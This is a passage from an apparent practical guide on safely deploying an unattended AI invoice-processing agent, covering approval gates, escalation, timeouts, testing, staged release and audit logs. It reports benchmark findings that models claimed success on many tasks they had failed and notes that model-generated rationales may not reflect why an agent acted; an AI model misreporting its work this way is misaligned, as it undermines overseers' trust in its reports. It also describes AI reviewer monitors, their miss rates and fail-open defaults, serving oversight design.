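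Makers should test any approval feature with a real trigger, because it may work only in interactive sessions. Glean, another agent vendor, limits confirmation prompts to interactive sessions in its web app, according to its *Human in the loop experience for actions*. A mode's name can also suggest more oversight than the mode provides. In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, "review mode" asks for approval only before changes to infrastructure. The agent can still send emails and post to Teams without asking, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*.

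### Approval at ServiceNow and Salesforce

ServiceNow lets makers run an agent in autonomous mode, without approval, or in supervised mode. To have a flow call an agent in supervised mode, the maker selects the agent and the mode, writes the agent's objective and names a "support user", according to ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* (updated February 2026). The flow pauses until that person responds in a chat panel, then continues with the agent's output. In ServiceNow's example, the agent drafts details of how someone resolved an IT incident, and the flow emails those details after the support user replies.

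Makers can also set supervised mode for individual tools, which ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* recommends for sensitive or critical actions. The invoice agent could then look up orders without approval and wait for it only before drafting a payment. However, the setting applies whatever the amount, so a $40 invoice would need approval just like a $40,000 one. To apply the $1,000 limit, the maker could create separate tools for small and large payments and have each reject amounts outside its range.

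Salesforce makers can put the approval in an ordinary automation. Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, describes a process that starts when a record changes. It combines approval steps, in which a person enters a decision on a screen, with background steps that run automatically. At the invoice company, a new payment proposal above $1,000 would start the process, and a background step would record the manager's decision in a status field. The payment workflow would act only on proposals with the status "approved".

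In Agentforce, the maker also has to check whether an approval step always runs or is left to the model. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* distinguishes between actions that the script always runs and actions that the model may choose to run. A Salesforce exercise about support cases puts the confirmation requirement in the written instructions ("Always confirm"). This is reasonable when an account manager is in the conversation and will probably notice a mistake, but for an unattended payment, the requirement belongs in the script or the flow.

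### When one model approves another's proposal

An AI stage lets a company have a second model approve what the first proposes. Microsoft promotes the feature for invoices, expenses, purchase orders and new suppliers, and its announcement claims that the AI "follows your rules exactly". Microsoft's documentation is more cautious and advises makers to ensure that financial transactions and other sensitive cases reach a human stage.

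The documentation also shows how a request might be approved without a decision by either a model or a person. An AI stage sometimes returns "Analysis failed", for example when its instructions are to approve expenses under $500 and reject those over $300, and the claim is for $400. By default, the request then continues to the next stage. In Microsoft's larger example, that stage is a condition that sends claims above $5,000 to a manager and approves all others. If the defaults work as described, a $4,000 claim that the model couldn't assess would be approved. A maker should test this case before relying on such a process, and place a manual stage where undecided requests will reach it.

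When a model decides whether to approve a payment, people still write the criteria, set the limits and handle the cases it escalates, and they may check a sample afterwards. But nobody has judged the individual payment, so the record should show the model, not the maker, as the approver.

A second model can still be a useful check. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a model that reviewed another model's actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check is not a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

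Anthropic's later experiment suggests that careful review is rarer than companies assume. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

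Anthropic's reviewing model doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't see the content of files and web pages either, which protects it from instructions hidden there. The invoice company can also withhold the first model's explanation, but its reviewing model has to read the invoice to check it, so both models can still make the same mistake.

Under the review rule, a second model is still worth adding as an extra filter because it costs so little. If a check costs 10 cents and catches half the errors, it pays for itself whenever an error would lose more than $20. The error rate after that check would fall from 1% to 0.5%, so human review would be worth its cost only for potential losses above $2,000, assuming reviewers still caught 80% of the errors. They might catch fewer, because the errors a model misses are probably harder to spot.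 The company should keep its $1,000 limit until it has measured what share of errors the model catches and what share of the rest reviewers catch.

### Deciding when to escalate

An approval gate stops every case of a certain kind, whereas an escalation responds to a problem in one case. UiPath, an automation software vendor, gives examples such as a tool that fails or returns data in an unexpected form. For the invoice agent, the main causes might be as follows.

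| Cause | Example | Detected by | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | The invoice has no order number | Fixed rule | The buyer, or purchasing if the buyer is unknown |
| A conflict | The invoice price is higher than the order price | Fixed rule | An accounts clerk |
| A limit | The day's drafts have reached the daily limit | Fixed rule | The head of accounts |
| A technical failure | The accounting system doesn't answer | Fixed rule | IT support, with a copy to accounts |
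| An angry or worried person | A supplier threatens to stop deliveries | Model | The head of accounts, the same day |

Only the last row needs a model, because suppliers express anger in many ways. The agent should escalate an angry email even if the invoice is in order, since the supplier wants an answer from a person.

Leaving the other causes to the model would be less reliable. Orbe, a user on Salesforce's Trailhead forum, described an Agentforce agent that finished a task and asked whether it could transfer the customer to a person. Nothing happened when the customer answered "yes" or "ok", but the transfer worked when they typed "escalate". This is one user's report, but a maker who tested only with the word "escalate" would have missed the fault. The destination also has to work, and in Agent Script, Salesforce requires an active connection to Omni-Channel, its system for routing work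 to staff, before an agent can hand over a conversation.

Escalating whenever the model reports confidence below, say, 90% is unreliable. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that answers marked 90% are right nine times out of ten. A model that misreads an amount may still report high confidence, because nothing flags the mistake. Text in the email can also influence the number.

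A model's uncertainty carries some information. In the autonomy study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

The company can use its own invoices to test how well the model's confidence score identifies errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 invoices contain errors, and the model gives low confidence scores to 50 invoices, including four of those ten. Escalating the 50 catches four errors and misses six, and reviewers check 46 invoices unnecessarily. Escalating on low confidence may still be worthwhile, but only in addition to the fixed rules.

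### What the person receives and who takes over

A person who takes over a case shouldn't have to repeat the agent's work. The agent's escalation message should begin with the decision needed, then give the facts and their sources, what the agent has already done, what remains blocked and when an answer is due. For example, the agent might write that invoice 2210 is for $4,300 but the order is for $3,400, that the delivery note lists no extra items, that the company has neither paid nor replied to the supplier, and that payment is due on the 28th. The clerk can then approve the difference, dispute it or ask the buyer.

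ServiceNow's *Approval assistance AI agent*, updated in August 2026, can help reviewers by collecting their pending approvals, showing the details of each request and generating a checklist from the company's guidance. A checklist could make reviews more thorough, but a model writes it, so someone should compare a few checklists with the actual policy.

Someone must also be responsible for answering each request. UiPath lets makers send every escalation to one named person or to the group member with the least work. A single person learns how the agent behaves and notices patterns, but the process stops when that person is on holiday, a problem that also applies to ServiceNow's support user. If a request goes to five people and the first response counts, each may leave it to the others. A group works better if the system assigns each case to one member and reassigns it if that member doesn't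 answer within a set time.

The company also has to check that the reviewers can keep up. If 36 cases arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 30, the backlog reaches 30 after five working days, and they will be tempted to clear it by approving faster. AWS recommends monitoring the queue length for this reason.

### When nobody answers

Microsoft and ServiceNow describe these requests without mentioning a time limit for the answer, so the maker has to add one. Without a limit, an unanswered request can leave an invoice waiting indefinitely. AWS advises passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

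"Approve if nobody objects" is an unsafe default for a payment. A manager may not respond because they agree, but also because they are ill, the email went to spam or the approval system is down, and the workflow can't tell which. The rule would also remove the approval gate when the fewest people are watching, such as during holidays, and a fraudster could time an invoice to take advantage of this.

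In September 2025, Microsoft introduced a preview feature in Copilot Studio that lets companies connect an outside monitoring system, such as Microsoft Defender, to check an agent's planned actions. If the system doesn't respond within one second, the agent "assumes approval", according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio adds near real time security controls for AI agents* (2025). This keeps a slow monitor from stopping every agent in the company, which may be reasonable when the feature is an additional check on a chat agent. But the monitor can't check actions during an outage, so a company shouldn't count the feature as an approval gate.

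Anthropic chose the opposite default for Claude Code's automated check. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person. If there is no user interface for asking, Claude Code ends the run instead.

The invoice company can wait because most of its invoices aren't due for weeks. If a request goes out at 9:20 on Monday, the workflow could send a reminder at 2 p.m. and pass the request to a second approver at 9:20 on Tuesday. At 9:20 on Wednesday it would cancel the request and put the invoice on a clerk's list, still unpaid. Invoices close to their due date need a shorter schedule. The request should also state the deadline in local time, since Microsoft's approvals always show times in UTC.

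Waiting for approval is not always safe. If an agent monitors a refrigerated warehouse and the temperature rises at night, the stock could spoil before anyone answers. The company should therefore decide in advance what the workflow does if nobody responds, such as switching on the backup cooling and calling the person on duty. Someone with the authority to decide has then already approved that specific action for that situation, so nobody has to treat an unanswered message as consent.

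An answer can also arrive too late. If the manager clicks "Approve" on Thursday, after the workflow has cancelled the request and a clerk has taken over the invoice, the click must not start a payment. The workflow should tell the manager that the request has expired and who is now handling the invoice.

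## Testing the agent before it acts on live events

The invoice company assumed that 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong when it set its $1,000 approval limit. It needs to check that error rate before the agent handles real money.

Testing proceeds in order of rising risk. First the maker runs past invoices through the agent and compares the results with what the accounts staff did. Then the agent processes live invoices in parallel with the staff, but without permission to change any records. After that it handles a small share of the invoices for real, and the company increases the share only if the results remain good.

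### Replaying past events

Copilot Studio can test an agent with the recorded payload of a past event. According to Microsoft's undated instructions for agents with a built-in trigger, the maker first causes the event once, for instance by sending an invoice to the mailbox, then selects the test icon beside the trigger, picks that event from a list of recent ones and starts the test. An activity map shows how the agent reacts. Once published, the agent reacts automatically to every matching event. The instructions include no intermediate stage, such as reacting to every tenth invoice, so the maker has to build a gradual release into the trigger condition or the workflow.

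A test that replays a recorded payload may still use the agent's live tools, so the maker should assume that it reaches the real accounting system and that a successful run creates a real payment proposal. Replaying an old invoice can also stop the test too early. If the maker replays an invoice from March against today's records, the duplicate check finds that the company has already paid it. The agent correctly stops, but the test shows little about how it handles a new invoice.

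A test copy of the accounting system solves both problems, provided the maker restores it to its state just before each invoice arrived. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) has 507 business tasks, and they reset the database before every attempt so that changes from one attempt could not affect another.

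Staff make mistakes too, so comparing the agent's results with their decisions takes some care. Suppose the maker replays 500 invoices and the agent's result differs from the clerk's in 30. Someone who handled none of those invoices should read all 30, and might find that the agent was wrong in 18, the clerk was wrong in nine, and either answer was acceptable in three. Reading a sample of the 470 that agree also helps, because a duplicate invoice that both the clerk and the agent missed counts as agreement.

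A high rate of agreement can hide the errors that matter most. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which agents screen supplier invoices and flag the ones a person should stop. It gives equal weight to how often the agent's decision is right and what share of the faulty invoices it flags. If five invoices in 100 are faulty, an agent that flags none scores 95% on the first measure and zero on the second. The invoice company should set a separate target for the second, because a missed fault is usually worse than an unnecessary question.

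### Choosing the test cases

Past invoices include many ordinary cases but very few dangerous ones. *AppSci-Bench* includes this problem by design. Its builders work from material that has no examples of several kinds of fault, so they have to ask the people who know the process. The maker of the invoice agent can likewise ask the clerks what has gone wrong over the years and make up a test invoice for each problem they describe.

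| Kind of case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A $640 invoice matches its order | One payment proposal for $640 |
| Missing field | The invoice has no order number | A question to the buyer and no proposal |
| Contradictory documents | The invoice lists 100 chairs, the delivery note 80 | No proposal until a clerk has decided |
| Duplicate | The same invoice arrives in two emails | One proposal in total |
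| Must escalate | A supplier threatens to stop deliveries | A message to the head of accounts the same day |
| No action | A supplier sends a newsletter as a PDF | No proposal and no message |

To test how the agent handles contradictions, the maker can copy a method from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). Accounting experts built ten fictional companies for this benchmark and kept a register of every contradiction they planted. The maker can keep a similar register in an ordinary spreadsheet and use it to trace a failed test to the contradiction that caused it.

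Another useful test is a task the agent cannot complete. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates such tasks by running several agents on a task, finding the tools that every successful run used, and removing those tools. The maker of the invoice agent can do the same by disabling the purchase-order lookup and sending in a normal invoice. The agent should escalate the invoice. If it drafts a payment, it has guessed instead of checking the purchase order.

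The maker should judge each test case by checking the records afterwards, never by the agent's own account. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, a benchmark from the automation company Zapier, found that three leading models declared success in 72%, 84% and 91% of the tasks they had failed. Often they had processed only part of a list but reported it as finished. Even checking both the reply and the tool calls can miss an error. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a Salesforce benchmark, describe an agent that charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply was correct and it had called the right tools in the right order. Only the customer's loyalty balance, 310 points instead of 155, showed the second charge. For four systems they examined, grading replies alone would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points.

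They also count an attempted forbidden action as a failure. That is a sensible rule for the invoice agent. If the agent tries to change a supplier's bank details and the accounting system blocks the change, the permissions have worked, but the maker still needs to know about the attempt.

An agent that has crashed passes every no-action test case. Zapier's benchmark had a similar problem, and its scoring removes the credit a model could get by doing nothing, according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a language model. To catch this, the maker can pair each no-action case with one that requires action, such as a newsletter and a real invoice from the same sender.

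### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent handles 300 invoices without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1% this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower still. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. The result does not rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean about 20 wrong invoices among the month's 2,000.

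As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*. After thirty clean runs, which many makers would consider thorough, the error rate could still be as high as 10%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or two wrong invoices a month, the company would need about 3,000 clean runs. One error in the 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Most of the cost of testing is people's time. At 25 credits a run, 300 runs cost at most $75, but checking the results at four minutes each takes 20 hours, which costs $1,200.

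The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the test invoices resemble those that will arrive. *AssetForge* (2026) notes that its three trials of the same 600 tasks are not 1,800 different tasks. Similarly, running 30 invoices ten times each produces 300 runs but provides evidence about only 30 invoices. Three hundred different invoices are little better if they all come from five familiar suppliers. The company therefore needs a set of hard cases to find faults and a separate random sample of real invoices to measure the error rate, because a rate calculated from both together would describe neither.

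The sample also loses its value as a test once the maker has used it to improve the agent. If the maker rewords the instructions until all 300 invoices come out right, the instructions may work only for those 300. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by choosing the rule for human review on one set of cases, freezing it, and then testing it on cases not used to choose it.

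Their results also show that the error rate alone doesn't determine how much review an agent needs. They tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. Two were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76% with human help, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases and only 29.6% of the second's. The second agent's errors were presumably easier to pick out in advance. The invoice company should therefore note, for each error in its test, whether a fixed rule or the approval gate would have stopped it.

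To see the effect of a different approval limit, such as $800, the company can recalculate from saved results, because approval comes after the agent has finished its proposal. But the maker has to run the case again if a person's answer changes what the agent does next, as when a buyer supplies a missing order number.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model can respond differently to the same input, so one correct run shows only that the agent can handle an invoice. Researchers measure ability with pass@*k*, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and reliability with pass^*k*, the share on which it succeeds in all *k*.

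Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but succeeded all 20 times on only 10.93%. A sales demonstration shows something close to the first figure, since the presenter can repeat a run that went wrong. That figure is of little use for judging an unattended agent, because nobody is there to choose the good attempt and a bad one may already have changed the accounts.

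Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts, and it succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.53% of the tasks. If its chance of success were 66.5% on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on only 0.03% of them, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks.

The invoice company can use this pattern. If the maker runs each hard case ten times and the agent handles credit notes correctly in seven, a fixed rule can send all credit notes to a clerk and leave the agent the kinds it handles reliably. Ten correct runs out of ten are encouraging, but the agent could still fail up to 26% of the time on that case, so the cases where failure is most expensive need more runs.

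### How agents score on business tasks

Benchmarks give a first idea of what to expect, although they go out of date quickly. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, May 2025), a benchmark from Salesforce, tested agents on 19 kinds of customer-management task at two fictional companies. At the company that sold to consumers, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 58.3% of the time when the request was complete in one message and 30.0% when it had to ask questions. At the company that sold to businesses, the rates were 54.1% and 35.1%. The often-quoted figures of 58% and 35% therefore come from different companies. The agents could only read data, so the benchmark did not test whether they would update records correctly.

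The 2026 benchmarks below let agents change records, and most of them grade the outcome.

| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard and Salimans | April 2026 | Office work across 47 simulated applications | 9.9% of tasks |
| Benchek and colleagues | July 2026 | 160 bookkeeping and month-end tasks | 56.4% of grading criteria; 2.6% of tasks on all eight attempts |
| Li and colleagues | August 2026 | 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and staff support | 66.5% of tasks; 47.5% on all 20 attempts |
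| Banerjee and colleagues | October 2026 | 555 customer-management tasks in nine fields | 83.6% of tasks |

The results behind the last row vary widely by field. The best models reached 95.9% on payments and 95.5% on IT service management, the kind of work ServiceNow is known for. The best score on customer support was 68.0%, and all 16 systems did worse there than overall. The headline scores also overstate reliability. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leader, averaged 85.5% over three rounds but succeeded in all three on only 78.2% of the tasks.

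Accounting is still hard for AI models. In *APEX-Accounting*, no model fully completed more than 21.5% of the tasks, even when one success in eight attempts was enough to count. But the typical task requires about seven files and must meet ten or more criteria, far more than matching one invoice to one order requires.

Scores can rise a lot in a few months. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which is undated but includes models from late 2026, lists top scores of 65% in finance, 68% in operations, 46% in support and 43% in human resources. Newer models probably account for most of the rise since April, though Zapier has also revised the benchmark. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, reported a best score of 48.6% on Zapier's private tasks. Its score was the share of objectives a model met without breaking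 a rule, whereas Zapier gives no credit for a partly finished task.

Few of these tasks resemble an unattended run. Li and colleagues, like Banerjee and colleagues, use a second model to play the customer or employee, who supplies missing facts when the agent asks. When a supplier's email starts the invoice agent, the agent has nobody to ask. AutomationBench comes closest, because the agent receives one instruction and then works alone until it finishes. But that instruction still comes from someone who wants something done, so the agent has less need to recognise when an event calls for no response.

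In another respect, AutomationBench is harder than most company work. Zapier deliberately added misleading records, and the agent has to find the right operation among about 500. When Zapier supplied hints about which operations to call, even small models solved roughly 80% to 100% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on the main benchmark but 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. The invoice agent has a handful of tools and a fixed order of steps, so its work is probably closer to the simple tasks, but the company can find out how close only by testing the agent on its own invoices.

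### Workflows the agent cannot see

Business systems already contain automations that react to changes in records, and an agent's correct action can set them off. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The employee now has more than three pieces, so a workflow lowers the employee's security clearance. A second workflow then takes away equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent receives two messages confirming that its assignments succeeded.

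On 50 longer tasks, four models reached the goal in 22% to 38% of cases, but did so without breaking any constraint in only 2% to 8%. When the agents could read a log of every change in the database, the rate without broken constraints rose to between 14% and 30%. Missing information therefore explains part of the problem, but the models also failed to work out consequences from the information they had. The four models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also chose tasks in which hidden workflows matter, so the figures don't show how often these failures would occur in an ordinary company.

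The invoice company could have such a workflow without anyone remembering it. Suppose an old automation closes a purchase order whenever someone drafts a payment against it. This never caused trouble because the clerks drafted payments only after the final delivery. The agent, however, drafts a payment after the first partial delivery. The order then closes, which blocks the supplier's next invoice.

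A test can find this only if the test copy contains the company's workflows and the maker compares all the records before and after the run, including those the agent had no reason to touch. The comparison can be long, as in an example log in *World of Workflows* that lists 88 changes in four tables after an update. The maker can save the expected changes for an ordinary invoice once and have a fixed rule flag anything else. Someone should also block outgoing email from the test copy before the run, or its workflows may email real suppliers.

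### Running in parallel and releasing in stages

In a parallel run, live invoices trigger the agent, so the maker has to publish it and must first stop it from writing to the accounting system. The maker can replace the payment tool with a stand-in that has the same name, description and fields, saves each proposed payment in a separate table and returns the usual confirmation. This is better than removing the tool because, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, the same model can behave differently with different tools. The agent's account should also have no permission to write to the accounting system during the run, in case the substitution fails.

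The clerks keep processing every invoice and do not see the agent's proposals, because they might copy them. Each evening a fixed rule compares the supplier, order and amount in the agent's proposals with the clerks' entries, and someone reads only the differences. A full month covers 2,000 invoices, including the month-end rush. It can expose faults that a replay misses, such as a filter that drops emails, an event that arrives twice or an order that reaches the accounting system an hour after the invoice. The test does not cover what happens after a real write, including the hidden workflows and lost confirmations.

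Those appear when the agent starts to handle invoices for real. The company could start with a random 5% of invoices, which is more informative than starting with small ones from familiar suppliers. Those would limit the damage but provide no evidence about the rest. At this stage, a clerk can approve every proposal, whatever the amount. That means reviewing five invoices a day, or 100 in the first month, which takes less than seven hours in total. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of handling all 100 correctly, so this stage can catch gross faults but cannot confirm a low error rate. If it goes well, the company might move to 25%, which adds 500 invoices in the second month, and then to all of them with the normal $1,000 limit.

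The company should write down the conditions for widening the agent's use before it sees any results, so that impatience to finish doesn't influence them. For example, one double payment might send the agent back to parallel running, while a misread delivery date might only require a correction. If the maker changes the agent to fix an error, the count of clean runs restarts at zero. Once the agent handles everything, the company moves from testing to monitoring, but it still needs to retest the agent when something changes.

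### When a test expires

A test result applies only to the combination of model, harness, instructions, tools and surrounding workflows that was tested. The vendor can change the model and harness even if the maker changes nothing. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 852 tasks built from real workplace sessions and argues that scores should always be reported with both the harness and the model.

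The effect of a change is hard to predict. A harness designed for accounting improved the scores in *APEX-Accounting* by only 1.2 percentage points on average. On AutomationBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 14.3% when Zapier gave it only the tools each task needed. A change that improves the average can also make the agent worse at handling one kind of invoice, so a new model needs testing even if it is better overall.

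Colleagues also change the system an agent works in. Someone in purchasing, for example, may add a workflow without knowing that the invoice agent exists. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can list all the rules in a production system or control how they change. Its benchmark uses a live ServiceNow system with 25 hidden rules and four versions of the same simulated organisation to test whether agents can keep up as the rules change.

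| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or harness | All hard cases, a new random sample and a week in parallel |
| New wording in the instructions, payload or tool descriptions | All hard cases several times and a new random sample |
| New tool, connector or permission | The same, plus attempts at forbidden actions |
| New or changed workflow on records the agent reads or writes | Every case that touches those records, with a before-and-after comparison |
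| New kind of input, such as another language or a newly acquired firm | A sample of the new documents |
| Different approval limit | A recalculation from saved results |

The maker should keep earlier test results and, after an update, compare them with the new ones case by case. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted the same 555 tasks twice and solved 480 each time, but 30 tasks had a different outcome in the second round. One new failure after an update may therefore be chance. If a case succeeded in all ten runs before the update but in only six of ten afterwards, something has probably changed.

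Vendors may not announce every change, so the company can also run 20 known cases in the test copy each week, which costs about $5 at 25 credits a run. To catch changes by colleagues, the administrators can add the invoice agent to the checklist they follow before altering a workflow in purchasing or accounts. If a change has already gone live without a test, the company can require approval for every invoice until it has the test results, though hearing about the change beforehand takes much less work.

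## Keeping an audit trail and watching the agent at work

When the agent handles live invoices, nobody knows the correct result for each one in advance, as someone does in a test, so the company depends on its records to find and explain mistakes. An audit trail is a record from which a third party can reconstruct what the agent did, under whose authority and on what information.

### What the record of a run must contain

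The third party might be an external auditor who asks in March why the company paid an invoice in December. By then the purchase order may have changed, someone may have reworded the agent's instructions, and the vendor may have replaced the model. The record therefore has to contain the values the agent used, because a link would take the auditor to the current version.

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed model for governing company AI systems, describes a customer-support agent that looks up a policy, opens a case and drafts a reply. The agent may have used an outdated policy or skipped an approval, and the logs may not have enough detail to show whether it did. For every piece of information an agent retrieves, *AGL-1* recommends recording the query, the identity behind it, the decision to allow or refuse access, and the ID and version of the source. Makers can easily forget to record the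 version because only one exists on the day of the run.

A complete record for one invoice might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run number | R-20481, repeated in every system the run touches |
| Event | Email received November 9, 2026, 9:14:05 |
| Payload | Email ID, sender's address, arrival time and link, with a stored copy of the attachment |
| Versions | Workflow 14, instructions 9, and the model and harness names shown by the platform |
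| Model's reading | Invoice 1052, order 7731, 20 lamps at $59, total $1,180 |
| Supplier lookup | Input: tax number. Result: supplier 204, approved, pays in 30 days |
| Order lookup | Input: 7731. Result: version 2, open, 20 lamps at $59 |
| Fixed rules | Arithmetic, duplicate and price checks passed; total above $1,000, so approval required |
| Approval | Request sent 9:15:10 with both documents; head of accounts approved 11:02:40 |
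| Payment call | Input: supplier 204, order 7731, $1,180. Result: proposal 5519 created 11:03:05 |
| Identity | The invoice agent's own account |
| Final state | Read from the accounting system at 11:04:00: one unpaid proposal for $1,180, due December 9 |

The last entry is a separate lookup because a confirmation from the payment tool doesn't prove that the accounting system contains the right proposal. Invoices that the agent stopped or escalated need the same kind of record, since suppliers are more likely to complain about those.

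The workflow can write most of these entries itself, using fixed rules. The agent's account should be able to add entries but not change or delete old ones. The records contain copies of suppliers' emails, so the company should limit who can read the records.

### What the platforms record

No platform produces this record without extra work. According to Microsoft's *Review agent activity*, an undated guide, Copilot Studio's activity page shows the payload, the steps, and each tool's inputs and outputs. However, people see only the runs they started or that used their credentials. A colleague who takes over the invoice agent may not see its earlier runs. If the company gives the agent its own account, new runs may not appear on the accountant's page either, so the maker should check the page after changing the login.

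Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, logs changes to an agent, such as edits to its components and each publication. It also logs use of the agent, but Microsoft describes these events as user interactions, such as asking a question. The company should run a test invoice to find out whether Purview also logs a run that no user started.

An audit log may not record everything its documentation lists. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of administrative change were missing from the log in September 2025, although Microsoft had documented them as logged. Microsoft fixed this by October, but in later tests two of the four appeared only occasionally or not at all, and Microsoft could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software and so benefits from such findings, but a company can repeat the test by changing a setting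 on a test agent and searching the log a day later.

Companies can also collect telemetry, the data that software sends out about its own operation. A maker can connect a single agent to Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service. According to Microsoft's *Capture telemetry with Application Insights*, the setting "Log conversation details" also controls whether the detailed traces include tool inputs and results, so a maker who leaves it off gets a list of steps without the amounts. A notice republished by itelio gives July 15, 2026 as the preview date for a wider export that covers a whole environment. Agents on the newer harness could use only this wider export, which worked only in managed environments.

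Copilot Studio also sends telemetry automatically to Microsoft's Agent 365. According to an undated Microsoft guide, the telemetry covers only authenticated sessions and cuts off long tool inputs and results. It also omits agents whose names exceed 42 characters, so an agent named "Supplier Invoice Matching and Payment Agent" (43 characters) would be missing.

In Salesforce, session tracing captures the user's message, the part of the agent that handled it and the response, while platform tracing captures the model calls, flows and code behind that response (Scott, 2026, *Agent Platform Tracing*). Both use the same trace ID, so an administrator can join them. Salesforce also has an audit trail for generative AI, which it says provides data for tracking an agent's actions and outputs. A company can export session traces with a beta feature described in Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session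 Tracing Data (Beta)*. The feature returns one session per request, so the invoice company would need 100 requests a day.

ServiceNow writes a row for each run, step and tool call. *You built an AI Agent. Now prove it works*, a guide by ServiceNow employee Nair, reviews a run in that order, opening the tool call only when a step looks wrong. The guide's sample run includes the record that triggered it, the account it used and the input and output of both searches. Workflows have a separate log, and ServiceNow's *Flow execution details retention* (March 2026) reports that by default the platform generates details only for test runs. The invoice company keeps eight of its ten steps in a workflow, so with that default it would have a good record of the model's reading but little about the checks that followed.

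| Record | Kept by default? | Limit | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio activity page | Yes, for users with an Exchange inbox | Only the viewer's own runs | Microsoft |
| Copilot Studio transcripts | Yes, but not in developer environments | 30 days | Microsoft's *Download conversation transcripts in Power Apps* |
| Purview audit log | Yes | No message text; some channels missing | Microsoft |
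| Application Insights export | No | Data can take 24 hours to arrive | Microsoft |
| Agentforce session tracing | No | Export covers sessions begun in the last 72 hours | Salesforce |
| Agentforce platform tracing | No | Nothing from before the company switched it on | Scott |
| ServiceNow tool calls | Yes | 13 months, or about 13 days | ServiceNow; Nair |
| ServiceNow flow details | Only for tests | Two weeks if completed, six if failed or cancelled | ServiceNow |

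The two figures for ServiceNow's tool calls can't both be right for the same system. The 13-month figure comes from the reference documentation, updated in October 2025, and Nair attributes the 13-day figure to community sources. An administrator can check which one is right by looking for the oldest row.

Many of these periods are too short for investigating payment errors. If a supplier reports a double payment after five weeks, the Copilot Studio transcript and the details of a completed ServiceNow flow will be gone. Administrators can keep transcripts longer by replacing the job that deletes them; Microsoft's example is 12 months. It is simpler to copy each run's record into the company's own archive on the same day and keep it for at least as long as the law requires.

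Deleting old records can change what a workflow does. ServiceNow stores an identifier to stop a flow set to "run once" from starting again, but deletes it after 12 months. If the trigger conditions are met again after that, the flow may run a second time.

### Why a full log can still mislead

When the agent runs with its maker's credentials, an entry may show that the accountant created proposal 5519 at 11:03, although the agent created it while the accountant was out. The accountant also creates proposals by hand, so an auditor can't tell from the name which ones the agent created. Until the agent has its own account, the workflow can write the run number into the description of every proposal it creates, which at least identifies the agent's proposals.

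The same number also helps link the records of a run that crosses several systems. The invoice run leaves records in the mail system, Copilot Studio, the workflow, the approval tool and the accounting system, each with its own IDs. Salesforce's trace ID links records inside Salesforce, but the accounting system may not store it. Without a shared number, someone has to match records by time and amount, which becomes guesswork if two $640 invoices arrive in the same minute. The workflow should create the number before it calls the model and pass it on with every call. Recording all times in UTC also prevents an approval from appearing to come an hour before its request.

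The model's own explanation doesn't prove why it acted either. On Copilot Studio's activity page, a reviewer can select "Show rationale" to see why the agent chose a tool. Microsoft says that AI generates this text on demand from the agent's description and activity, and warns that it may be inaccurate. The text is therefore written at the time of the review rather than during the run. Some models also show a chain of thought, the text they generate while working out a response. This does date from the run, but it may leave out what decided the choice.

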